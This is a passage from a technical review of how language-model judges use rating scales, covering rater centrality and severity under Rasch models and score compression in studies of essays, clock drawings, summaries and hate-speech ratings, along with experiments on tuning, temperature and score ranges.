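| Criterion difficulties | Infit | Residual–expected correlation | Spread of thresholds | Standard deviation of raw scores |
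|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −0.71 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | −0.04 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.95 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.60 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.96 |

When the criteria differed widely in difficulty, infit moved in the wrong direction. For the most central rater in the simulation, average infit rose from 0.90 to 1.45. The likely reason is that centrality affects infit in two opposite ways. Central raters' scores vary less at random, which lowers infit, but they also differ systematically from the predicted scores, which raises it. These systematic differences grow as the criteria get further apart in difficulty.

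The simulation probably makes the other indices look better than they are, because Jin and Eckes generated the scores from the same model that defines the weight. The plain standard deviation also did well partly because every rater scored a similar group of examinees. Still, infit did badly on real data too. In a speaking test with 31 raters, the correlation between raters' infit on a four-point scale and their infit on a three-point scale was only 0.09, compared with 0.76 for the standard deviation of raw scores.

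### How much centrality changes a ranking

Eckes and Jin fitted the model with weights to two sets of essays from the German language test for foreign university applicants. In the first, 18 raters scored 307 examinees on three criteria, and in the second, 12 raters scored 206 examinees on nine, all on a four-point scale. The weights ranged from 0.69 to 1.44 in the first set and from 0.80 to 1.32 in the second. The weights' correlations with severity were only −0.52 and −0.11, so one can infer little about how central a rater is from how harsh they are.

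The indirect indices gave mixed results here. The residual–expected correlation ordered the raters reasonably well, correlating at −0.71 and −0.77 with their weights, but no rater came near the −0.30 cut-off. The rater with the lowest infit in the second set (0.80) had a weight of 0.88 and leaned towards the ends of the scale.

Adding the weights hardly changed the ability estimates overall. The estimates with and without them correlated at 0.997 in the first set and 0.996 in the second. Yet examinees' ranks changed by an average of 4.01 places out of 307 in the first set, with a maximum of 24, and by an average of 3.55 places out of 206 in the second, with a maximum of 15. If a course admitted the top 20 of the 307, three of them would not be admitted if the model ignored centrality.

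The shifts are small, a little over 1% of the list on average, though they matter to the three people. They also measure only how far two models disagree. The model with weights fitted both sets better, but that doesn't show that its ranking is correct. The effect may be greater on longer scales, and Eckes and Jin report that Jin and Wang found a fairly strong effect on rankings with six categories. *A new item response theory model for rater centrality* (2022), which uses a different kind of model, reports that ignoring centrality led to poor ability estimates and underestimated reliability.

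Part of the harm to examinees comes from chance assignment, because most essays had only one or two raters and a strong essay gets a lower score from a rater who favors the middle of the scale. Having every judge score every item removes this element of chance, but the scores are still compressed, and the compression is harder to detect when all the judges share it.

### When every judge is compressed alike

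A rater's centrality weight is meaningful only relative to other raters' weights, because the equation contains only the product $\omega_j\tau_k$. Doubling every weight and halving every threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale, for instance by giving an expert rater a weight of 1. Eckes and Jin had no expert to use as a reference, so they set the average weight to 1.

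Suppose twelve judges all have a weight of 3 relative to human raters, whose thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. A researcher who fits the model to the judges' scores alone will find a weight of 1 for every judge and thresholds of −3, 0 and 3. The same thresholds would fit accurate judges using a rubric that reserves the end scores for exceptional items, so the researcher can't tell the two cases apart. The residual–expected correlation doesn't help, because the model's predictions come from the same compressed scores.

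Severity has the same problem. If a researcher sets the average severity to zero, a panel that is lenient as a whole looks neutral. Researchers can address both problems by including something from outside the panel, such as items of known quality or human scores for the items the panel rated. This matters more for panels of language models than for most human panels, because models with similar training may well share rating tendencies.

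### Twelve judges on 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli used human scores as the reference point for severity. Besides the 977 Brazilian essays, the study covered 1,400 English ones from four sets. Each of the twelve judges scored every essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses in advance, and the whole study cost about $460.

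On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below the humans on average, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge, scored 30 points above them, which gives the 219-point range mentioned earlier. On the English sets, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33% of the score range, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

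The Rasch model in this study has one set of thresholds for all judges and no centrality weight, so it cannot show which judges are more central. Infit was between 0.11 and 0.78, which under the old rule would have indicated widespread centrality. Sunkavalli instead attributes these values to the judges scoring all five criteria in one response, with scores that resembled one another more than the model allows. Given how infit behaves, there is little reason to prefer centrality as the explanation.

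The evidence on compression comes from comparing the judges' scores with human scores at different levels of essay quality. All eleven judges showed compression on the two English sets where it survived the check against regression to the mean. A rater model fitted only to the judges' scores would miss a shared tendency like this.

Sunkavalli's published variances also give a rough estimate of how much the judges compressed the Brazilian scores. A typical judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 137 points, compared with about 180 for the human scores, a ratio of 0.76. With an average correlation of 0.515, the calibration slope is 0.39. A one-point rise in a judge's score went with a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the human score, whereas it would go with a full point if the judge had shrunk scores by the ideal amount. These judges therefore used a narrower range than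 humans did, but still spread their scores more widely than their accuracy justified.

### The leaderboard test and the anchor essays

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge, ranking the judges by quadratically weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and compared the rankings before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could have produced one as large as 0.107.

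This null result is limited because the test could not have detected reversals smaller than about 0.11. It also does not apply to compression, which subtracting a constant does not undo. And it concerns how judges rank by their agreement with humans, not how they rank other models on a benchmark.

Severity matters more when people use the scores without adjusting them. Sunkavalli tried to correct for it with anchor essays, which already have human scores. The table gives the root-mean-square error on 400 other essays, averaged over the judges.

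| Correction, from 100 anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment (linear equating) | 154 |
| Match the score distribution (equipercentile) | 178 |

With only ten anchor essays, the simple subtraction reduced the error to 167 points. Distribution matching did worst of the three corrections. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that, at this judge's level of accuracy, restoring the human spread adds error even if the distributions match perfectly. If the human scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation with the judge's scores is $r$, the best straight-line adjustment leaves an error of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, while matching the human mean and spread leaves $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $\sigma = 180$ and $r = 0.515$, these are 154 and 177 points, almost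 exactly what Sunkavalli measured.

The corrections have limits in practice too. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed on the human score but failed on the uncorrected score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting the average difference reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed despite failing on the human score, so 26% of the decisions were still wrong. A correction can also go out of date. Scores fell by an average of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so anyone who changed versions would have to score the anchor essays again.

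### Summary ratings and hate-speech ratings

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of 17 small open-weight judges and another to those of eight human raters. Both groups had scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each group used all five scores, but at different rates. The study shows little else about how either group used the scale, because each model applied one set of thresholds between scores to all its raters, and the software forced those thresholds into ascending order.

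The results do show that agreement within a panel can be misleading. The judges' estimates of summary quality had a reliability of 0.95, higher than the human raters' 0.86, partly because there were more judges. Yet the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.37. The rank correlation between the seven largest judges and the three human experts was much higher, at 0.69.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far ratings lay from the model's predictions, which they call residual hardness. Residual hardness for judges correlated only weakly with residual hardness for humans (0.15). On coherence, 35% of the judges' cases counted as hard, compared with 57% of the human cases. Coherence may have been easier for the judges to rate, or they may have given most summaries similar coherence scores, which would be easy to predict.

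Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, examined the thresholds directly. Nine language models rated 5,990 social media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech, in which most questions had five answer options. On a scale that works as intended, each threshold is higher than the one before. The thresholds followed this order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but were in no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Some answers to those three questions were therefore not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76.

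Disordered thresholds are almost the opposite of central tendency, because raters skip some intermediate answers instead of overusing them. Human raters produce them too. The survey's creators had already merged answer options on several questions, including these three, because human raters did not use the options as intended.

Sachdeva and Boudol then compared a scale built from the models' ratings alone with the original human scale. The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the models set a higher bar for the most serious questions. When the comments and questions were fixed at their human values, all nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were quicker to rate comments as hateful. The models' ratings alone could not have shown this, because they only place each model relative to the others. The models applied the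 overall label of hate speech more readily than their general severity would predict, but they were mostly stricter about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. In one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters saw a call for genocide, but only one of the nine models did.

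## Observed score distributions: the middle, the top or one number

Researchers noticed overused scores almost as soon as they began using GPT models as judges. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, had GPT-4 score 54 sets of translations, sentence by sentence, from 0 to 100. Nearly all the scores were multiples of five. When GPT-4 saw only the source sentence and the translation, just over 60% of its scores were exactly 95. When it also saw a human translation, the share was 53.3%.

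Kocmi and Federmann pointed out that the translations came from strong systems and may really have been similar in quality. The scores were still useful for comparing systems. Even without the human translation, GPT-4's average scores put 87.6% of pairs of systems in the same order as expert ratings did. This was possible because a system that gets slightly more scores below 95 than another can have a lower average. GPT-4 was worse at comparing single sentences, perhaps because of tied scores.

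For *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which rated news summaries from 1 to 100. Most scores were between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95 and almost nothing below 60. Some of the crowding near the top may have been correct, since experts who scored the summaries from 1 to 5 mostly gave them a 4 or 5 for factual consistency. But there is no reason for the quality of summaries to bunch at multiples of five, so the peaks must come from the models, which favour round numbers as human raters do.

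### Clock drawings: few scores at the ends

The clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed audit of a judge that avoids the ends of a scale. The drawings come from a US health survey in which people aged 65 and over drew a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues picked 100 drawings for each human score from 1 to 5 and added all 97 available drawings with a 0. Four language models scored these 597 drawings using a one-line description of each score. The table compares the language models with the best image model that the team trained on the survey's drawings.

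| Model | Average absolute error | Within one point | Share of drawings worth 4 or 5 that it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 85% |

GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of those 100. On 386 drawings from Thailand, GPT-5's errors were again mostly towards the middle. The models mainly overused 1 and 4, so their scores shifted away from the ends more than they clustered around the centre. This is probably why GPT-5's calibration slope was only slightly lower than the image model's.

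GPT-5's errors look different at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that deserved a 0 but to only two of those that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two levels apart to some extent but applied a strict standard for a 0. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 of those that deserved a 5. These counts suggest that GPT-5 could not tell a 4 from a 5, or that it used different criteria from the human raters. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that GPT-5 can give a 5, so its failure to do so for the best drawings is a scoring habit and not a limit of perception. But a rater who saw the difference and held back would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

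Zhang and colleagues also found that 34.0% of GPT-5's scores were wrong in the direction of the middle, compared with 25.6% of the image model's. However, the published error figures imply that GPT-5 gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings and the image model to about 42%, so roughly 60% of each model's errors were towards the middle. Any error on a drawing whose correct score is 0 or 5 must be in that direction, because the scale ends there. Better evidence that the language models avoided the ends is that they used 0 and 5 much less often than the human raters did, while the image model's scores had nearly the same distribution as the human ones.

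Two changes to the prompt did not remove the pattern.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average absolute error | Correct on drawings worth 0 | Correct on drawings worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored example drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues added five examples for each score to test whether GPT-5 avoided the end scores because it could not recognize drawings that deserved them. They removed the medical terms to test whether it was being cautious about anything that resembled a diagnosis. They conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models. The result of removing the medical terms counts against medical caution, at least as the main cause. But the examples more than doubled accuracy at the top score, so a good part of the problem there was that the prompt, which described a 4 as "reasonably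 accurate" and a 5 as "accurate", did not explain the standard.

How much these errors matter depends on how a clinic uses the scores. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, and GPT-5's typical errors, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4, do not change that classification. The other three models scored more than half of the good drawings at 3 or below, which would have raised many false alarms.

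### What a balanced sample reveals

The balanced sample made these errors much easier to see. It included all 97 drawings scored 0 in the survey's test portion, which had roughly 12,700 drawings in total. An ordinary random sample of 597 drawings would have included about five of them. GPT-5 would have scored about three of those five as 1, and three one-point errors would hardly change any average.

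But a balanced sample also gives more weight to mistakes in the human scores. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drawings deserve a 0 and 200 deserve a 1, and that the human raters mistakenly give a 0 to 5% of those 200. Half of the 20 drawings scored 0 then deserve a 1, and a perfect judge would seem to overrate them. The drawings scored 0 would make up 2% of a random sample but a sixth of a sample balanced over six scores. Some of GPT-5's 57 errors at the bottom may actually be human scoring mistakes like these.

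### Learners' essays: low scores and shallow slopes

In a study of essays by English learners, judges also compressed the scale, but their scores clustered below the middle. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges score 258 essays from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, for a total of 1,548 essay-trait pairs. Three of the judges were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two were versions of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The human score for each pair was the average of two trained raters' scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up.

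The five judges' calibration slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from noise in the human scores. Suppose the human score is $y = q + u$, where $q$ is the true quality and $u$ is random error, and that the judge's score rises by $b$ points on average for each point of true quality. A regression of the judge's scores on the human ones then gives

$$\text{slope} = b \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

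Error in the human scores spreads them out, but the judge's scores do not vary with it. Random error in the judge's own scores scatters them around the line without changing the slope on average. A judge that is noisy but not compressed therefore has $b = 1$, and its slope falls below 1 only because of the error in the human scores.

To estimate the size of that effect, Rao and Callison-Burch regressed one rater's scores on the other's and got a slope of 0.50. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, half of the variance in a single rater's scores reflects real quality. Averaging two raters halves the error variance, which raises that share to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25), or 0.67. A judge as noisy as one rater, but with no compression, would therefore have a slope of about 0.67, or somewhat less because of the rounding. Rao and Callison-Burch don't give this figure, but they do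 note that such a judge's slope would exceed 0.50. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives values of $b$ between roughly 0.4 and 0.7, so label noise accounts for only part of the shallow slopes and some real compression remains.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges were severe, with averages between 0.54 and 1.04 levels below the raters' average. Human scores were at level 4 or 5 for 36.3% of the pairs, but no judge put more than 4.2% there. Only one pair had a human score of 1, but each judge gave that score between 30 and 376 times, so the judges were not generally reluctant to use the ends of the scale. Shrinkage towards the average essay cannot explain the severity, because it would not change the judges' average.

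Severity also lowered the judges' exact agreement with the human scores. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every judge score, agreement rose from 13–30% to 47–60%, while the slopes stayed almost the same. The two human raters gave the same score on 51% of the pairs.

The judges may have been more severe because they had only the rubric, which described level 5 as "native-like", while the raters had learned to expect the errors that learners make at that age. The judges differed most from the raters on grammar, where the rubric gives only the number of errors an essay may contain, and least on cohesion, where it lists things to look for, such as transitional words. No experiment has tested this explanation. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, averaged only about 0.2 levels below the raters.

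Other essay studies show that scores crowd in different places. The judges in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays were mostly severe too, especially on strong essays. But in *MAGIC* (2025), a system for scoring essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, the small model Gemma 3 12B kept its scores near the middle while human raters used the whole range.

### Chief executives: the midpoint with few low scores

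*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found a mixture of midpoint use and leniency. GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives one at a time, given only the names of the executive and the company. One version of the scale had verbal labels, from "Unsatisfactory" (1) through "Meets Expectations" (3) to "Outstanding" (5). In the other, the model chose which fifth of S&P 500 executives the person belonged to.

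Rilke and Sliwka then used the same two scales for a task with an objective result. Online workers had typed out distorted text from ten pages of images. The prompt gave a worker's result on one random page, together with the average and spread of all workers' results. The table shows the percentage of people who received each score.

| Score | Executives, verbal labels | Executives, fifths | Typing, verbal labels | Typing, fifths |
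|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 22.3 |

The scores in the first column are not necessarily wrong, because no fixed share of executives has to exceed expectations. They also resemble the ratings people give at work. Rilke and Sliwka collected ten published distributions of workplace ratings, and none had more than 9% of employees in the lowest two categories. Some scores in the second column must be wrong, since each fifth has to contain 20% of the executives. A rater who knew little about most of them might reasonably put many in the middle fifth, but that cannot explain why GPT-5-mini put 47% in the top two fifths and under 4% in the bottom two. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out, but only 0.8% of executives got the lowest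 score and the average rose further.

In the typing task, the judge had the same information about each worker under both scales. It gave 56.5% of workers a 3 when 3 meant "Meets Expectations" and 15.8% when 3 meant the middle fifth. The midpoint scores in this task therefore came from the meaning of the scale, not from an inability to tell the workers apart.

GPT-5-mini also estimated each worker's overall percentage of correct answers. Its estimates almost exactly followed the line 20.2 + 0.525 × the page result, which moves each result 47.5% of the way towards 42.5, the average given in the prompt. In this case, an accurate rater would compress the results about as much. Human raters with the same information used a similar slope on average, but individuals differed widely. The human raters also gave about 10 points more when a worker's bonus depended on the score.

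Leniency was stronger with job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality and then rated them without knowing the levels. With verbal labels, it mostly gave a 2 or 3 to applications from the lowest level. When it rated five applications at a time, with scores defined as fifths, it gave each score to about 20% of the applications. That result may overstate how well the model rates applications, because it also wrote them and could have found its own levels easy to recognise.

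### The top of the scale, or a single score

Scores often cluster near the top of the scale when judges rate the output of other language models. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, for example, the chat responses that people preferred often averaged above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. The Qwen3 judges also gave scores near 10 for research mathematics.

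In Lyu and Thompson's data on workplace tasks, many judges scored the same 4,501 responses on the same nine-point scale, so their scores can be compared directly. The workers' average was 6.97. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8, and two versions of Qwen3.5-9B further trained on workers' ratings mostly gave 8s and 9s. But Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 3.7 and GPT-5.4-mini about 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the full survey of 45,796 responses, and each gave a 9 to fewer than one in 2,000.

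Every judge scored the same responses, so the responses cannot explain these differences. A model's scoring pattern can also change with the prompt and the task. One of the trained Qwen judges found about 90% of the responses acceptable when it scored them one at a time, but 51% when it saw all the responses to a task together, along with some examples that workers had rated. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, Llama-3.3-70B's scores tracked the human scores about as well as the other judges' did, which nearly constant scores could not have done.

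The wording of the workplace scale may have contributed to Llama's 8s. An 8 meant that a response needed no edits to be "of average quality", so a judge that found every response competent but ordinary would give them all an 8. Similarly, "Meets Expectations" is the natural rating for an executive who doesn't stand out. Whether a judge's scores cluster in the middle or near the top may depend partly on where the scale puts an ordinary, satisfactory item. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini gave low scores on the same scale, so the wording isn't the whole explanation.

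### Tasks, scales and items

In these studies, scores crowded near the top mostly when judges rated the output of capable AI systems, such as translations, summaries and chat answers. Judges favored particular numbers most clearly on 100-point scales, where the prompt leaves most values undescribed. They avoided the end scores on short scales with a description for every score, which was visible in the clock study because it included many very good and very bad items. They gave severe scores when they applied demanding rubrics to human work, where the top level describes near-perfection. These are loose associations from a handful of studies, and the task, the scale and the quality of the items usually changed together.

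Scores can also cluster because the items are similar, which can be mistaken for a habit of the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their judges on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings. A baseline that gave every reply the same score matched the human ratings 60% of the time, more often than any of the five judges in the essay comparison. On such a set, a judge that gave nearly every reply the same score would look accurate. Testing whether it could tell good replies from bad would require a more varied set.

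Comparison with human scores doesn't fully settle the matter, since human raters have habits too. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also rated how engaging chatbot replies were on two datasets, with the same wording and three-level scale. The language models and the main version of Jev averaged 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human raters on the first dataset, and 0.01 to 0.31 levels below them on the second. The human raters had used the top level for 59% of their ratings on the first dataset and 35% on the second. The first dataset's replies may have been more engaging, in which case the judges missed the difference, or its human raters may have been more generous.

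## Controlled experiments on why judges repeat one score

Researchers have studied why judges repeat a score by changing one factor at a time while keeping the items the same. They have varied the judge's training, the range of allowed scores, and the order and labels of the rubric's levels.

### Before and after tuning

Developers train a language model to continue text and then tune it to behave like an assistant. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with good responses, and preference tuning uses people's choices between responses. Almost every judge is a tuned model. Sato and colleagues suspected that tuning makes judges overuse particular numbers, because other researchers had found that tuning makes a model's output less diverse.

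They compared four open models, of seven or eight billion parameters, with their tuned versions. Each model gave scores from 0 to 9 to 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs. It scored every translation ten times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is), and the final score was the average. The table gives the excess kurtosis of the final scores and their correlation with human scores for English–German.

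| Model | Kurtosis before tuning | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(One table in the paper gives 21.05 for the tuned Qwen2, apparently repeating Llama's figure, but later tables give 4.21.) A kurtosis of 128 is about what would result if all but seven or eight of the 1,000 translations had the same score. The tuned models' scores clustered around 8.

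The effect was less uniform elsewhere. Kurtosis rose after tuning in all 12 tests on grammar corrections and 30 of 36 on word difficulty, but in only 15 of 28 on translations: all seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen2. For Nepali–English and Sinhala–English, it rose only slightly and only for Gemma, and no tuned model's scores were heavily concentrated on particular values.

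Sato and colleagues suggest that these two pairs were exceptions because tuning data contain little Nepali or Sinhala. Their results on word difficulty count against this explanation, because kurtosis rose in all four models for Sinhala but in only one for English.

Scores may also have collapsed in some cases where kurtosis fell, since low kurtosis doesn't rule out collapse. On Romanian–English, Llama's kurtosis fell from 0.56 to −1.45, yet Sato and colleagues list this pair among those where the tuned models' scores were heavily concentrated.

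### Varied scores from untuned models

The comparison assumes that the untuned models' varied scores reflect some judgment. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have looked unbiased because they followed the instructions poorly and answered at random. Their method makes this hard to rule out. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 9 at random and averaged ten of them for each translation would produce scores with a kurtosis of −0.12. In 24 of the 28 translation tests, the untuned model's kurtosis was within 1 of zero. The scores weren't purely random, since most of them correlated with human scores, but random answers probably account for much of the variety.

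A check with scrambled text supports this caution. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares untuned and tuned versions of a 12-billion-parameter judge on three tasks. The untuned version's scores were spread out, but in every task it failed to score real items reliably above scrambled text, while the tuned version succeeded.

Tuned models usually judged better in the translation experiment too. Their scores correlated more strongly with human scores in 24 of 28 tests, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. On grammar corrections, the correlation was higher in 8 of 12 tests. Tuning therefore seems to have made most of these models more accurate, even when it also concentrated their scores.

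Among the tuned models, those with higher kurtosis agreed less with human scores, with a correlation of −0.60 for both translations and grammar corrections. Without Gemma's extreme result on English–German, the translation figure is still −0.58. Sato and colleagues infer that strong numerical bias undermines accuracy, and recommend using low kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. But poor accuracy could instead cause the high kurtosis. A model that can't tell good translations from bad ones would tend to give them similar scores, as the shrinkage account predicts for human raters, and those scores would also correlate poorly with human ones.

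Some separate evidence suggests that tuning narrows a model's choice of numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that random-number choices became less uniform after tuning in all 15 model pairs, and *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a strong preference for 7 in tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, Ansari's tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten, which judges use heavily on 100-point scales, so the preferences that tuning creates for random numbers evidently differ from those that appear in judging.

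### Temperature

If a judge repeats a score because its sampling isn't random enough, a higher temperature should reduce the repetition. Sato and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 on the tuned models. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially where it had been high, but did not necessarily make the scores more accurate. Agreement with human scores was best at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models.

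For example, suppose a judge gives every translation an 8 with probability 90%, and a 7 or a 9 with probability 5% each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 changes these probabilities to about 82% and 9% each. The scores vary more, but the extra variation is unrelated to quality.

Sampling can help if the probabilities a judge assigns to each score differ between items. At temperature 0, a model outputs its most probable score every time, so two stories can get the same score even if the model gives one of them a much higher chance of the next score up. Averaging several samples recovers some of that difference. Xu and colleagues averaged ten scores per item, and for Qwen3.5-9B the correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 at temperature 0 to 0.31 at higher temperatures. The other five judges in the study showed no such gain.

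### Changing only the numerical range

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on scales. The experiment changed only the lowest and highest scores that the prompt allowed, keeping the answers, criteria and judge the same. GPT-5-mini wrote 2,284 answers to mathematics, science and coding problems, prompts with explicit instructions, and open-ended requests, then scored its own answers on each range.

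On a scale of 0 to 5, the judge gave 78.9% of the answers a 5. This figure alone is weak evidence of collapse, because many of the answers were correct, the judge saw a reference answer whenever one was available, and a model may be lenient towards its own work. The differences between scoring ranges are more informative, because the judge scored the same answers on each range.

| Range | Most frequent score | Share of answers |
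|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% |

On a range of 6 to 7, the judge mostly gave the top score, 7.0. When the range moved to 6.2–7.2, it still mostly gave a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On average across six benchmarks, 81.5% of the converted scores from the 6.2–7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from the score given to the same answer directly on a 0–100 scale, compared with 16.0% for the 6–7 range.

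A preference for round numbers would explain the 7.0 but not the 4.6. It also would not explain why the most frequent score between 3.33 and 4.07 was 4.07 rather than 4. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

The language of the instructions also affected the scores. On a range from 0.74 to 1.48, the judge gave the top score to 33.9% of English answers when the instructions were in English, 14.3% when they were in Chinese, and 38.7% when they were in Japanese.

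### What the top score means

The original prompt gave the two ends of the range but didn't define them. Kim and colleagues therefore tested a version that reserved the top score for a fully correct, perfect answer and the bottom score for a completely incorrect one. They also tested a version that only listed the allowed values. The table shows how often the converted score on the 6.2–7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 range.

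| Benchmark | Original prompt | Allowed values listed | Ends defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Science (GPQA) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Defining the ends of the scale helped most where an answer is simply right or wrong. "Perfect" has no clear meaning for an open-ended request, and the judge gave the top score to only 24.2% of answers to such requests, even with the definition.

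These figures measure consistency with another scale, not accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the definition led the judge to give 95.4% of the answers the top score. That is fine if nearly all the answers were correct, but the definition did not help the judge distinguish between them.

### Larger judges and other scales

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with 17 judges, comparing the 0–5 scale with the 0.74–1.48 scale on science and mathematics answers. The table shows the share of answers whose converted score changed by more than 10 points, for the four model families with several sizes.

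| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 99.1% | – | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 88.0% | 72.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | 51.1% | – | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 15.7% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

Larger models were usually less sensitive to the range, but in the Qwen3 family the smallest model was the least sensitive. GPT-5.4's figure was 12.7%, and Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest of all, at 5.3%.

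A judge can order answers fairly well and still give scores that depend heavily on the scoring range. Gemma 3 4B gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 84.1% for Qwen3 8B. Yet the range affected Gemma's scores far more.

No ordinary scale is best for every judge and task. When Sato and colleagues changed the scale from 0–9 to 1–5, kurtosis on English–German fell for three of the tuned models but rose from 4.21 to 6.87 for Qwen2. Gemma's correlation with human scores improved from 0.08 to a still very low 0.14 on a 1–100 scale, while Llama and Qwen2 did best on 0–9. For grammar corrections, the 1–5 scale was best or joint best for every model except Qwen2.

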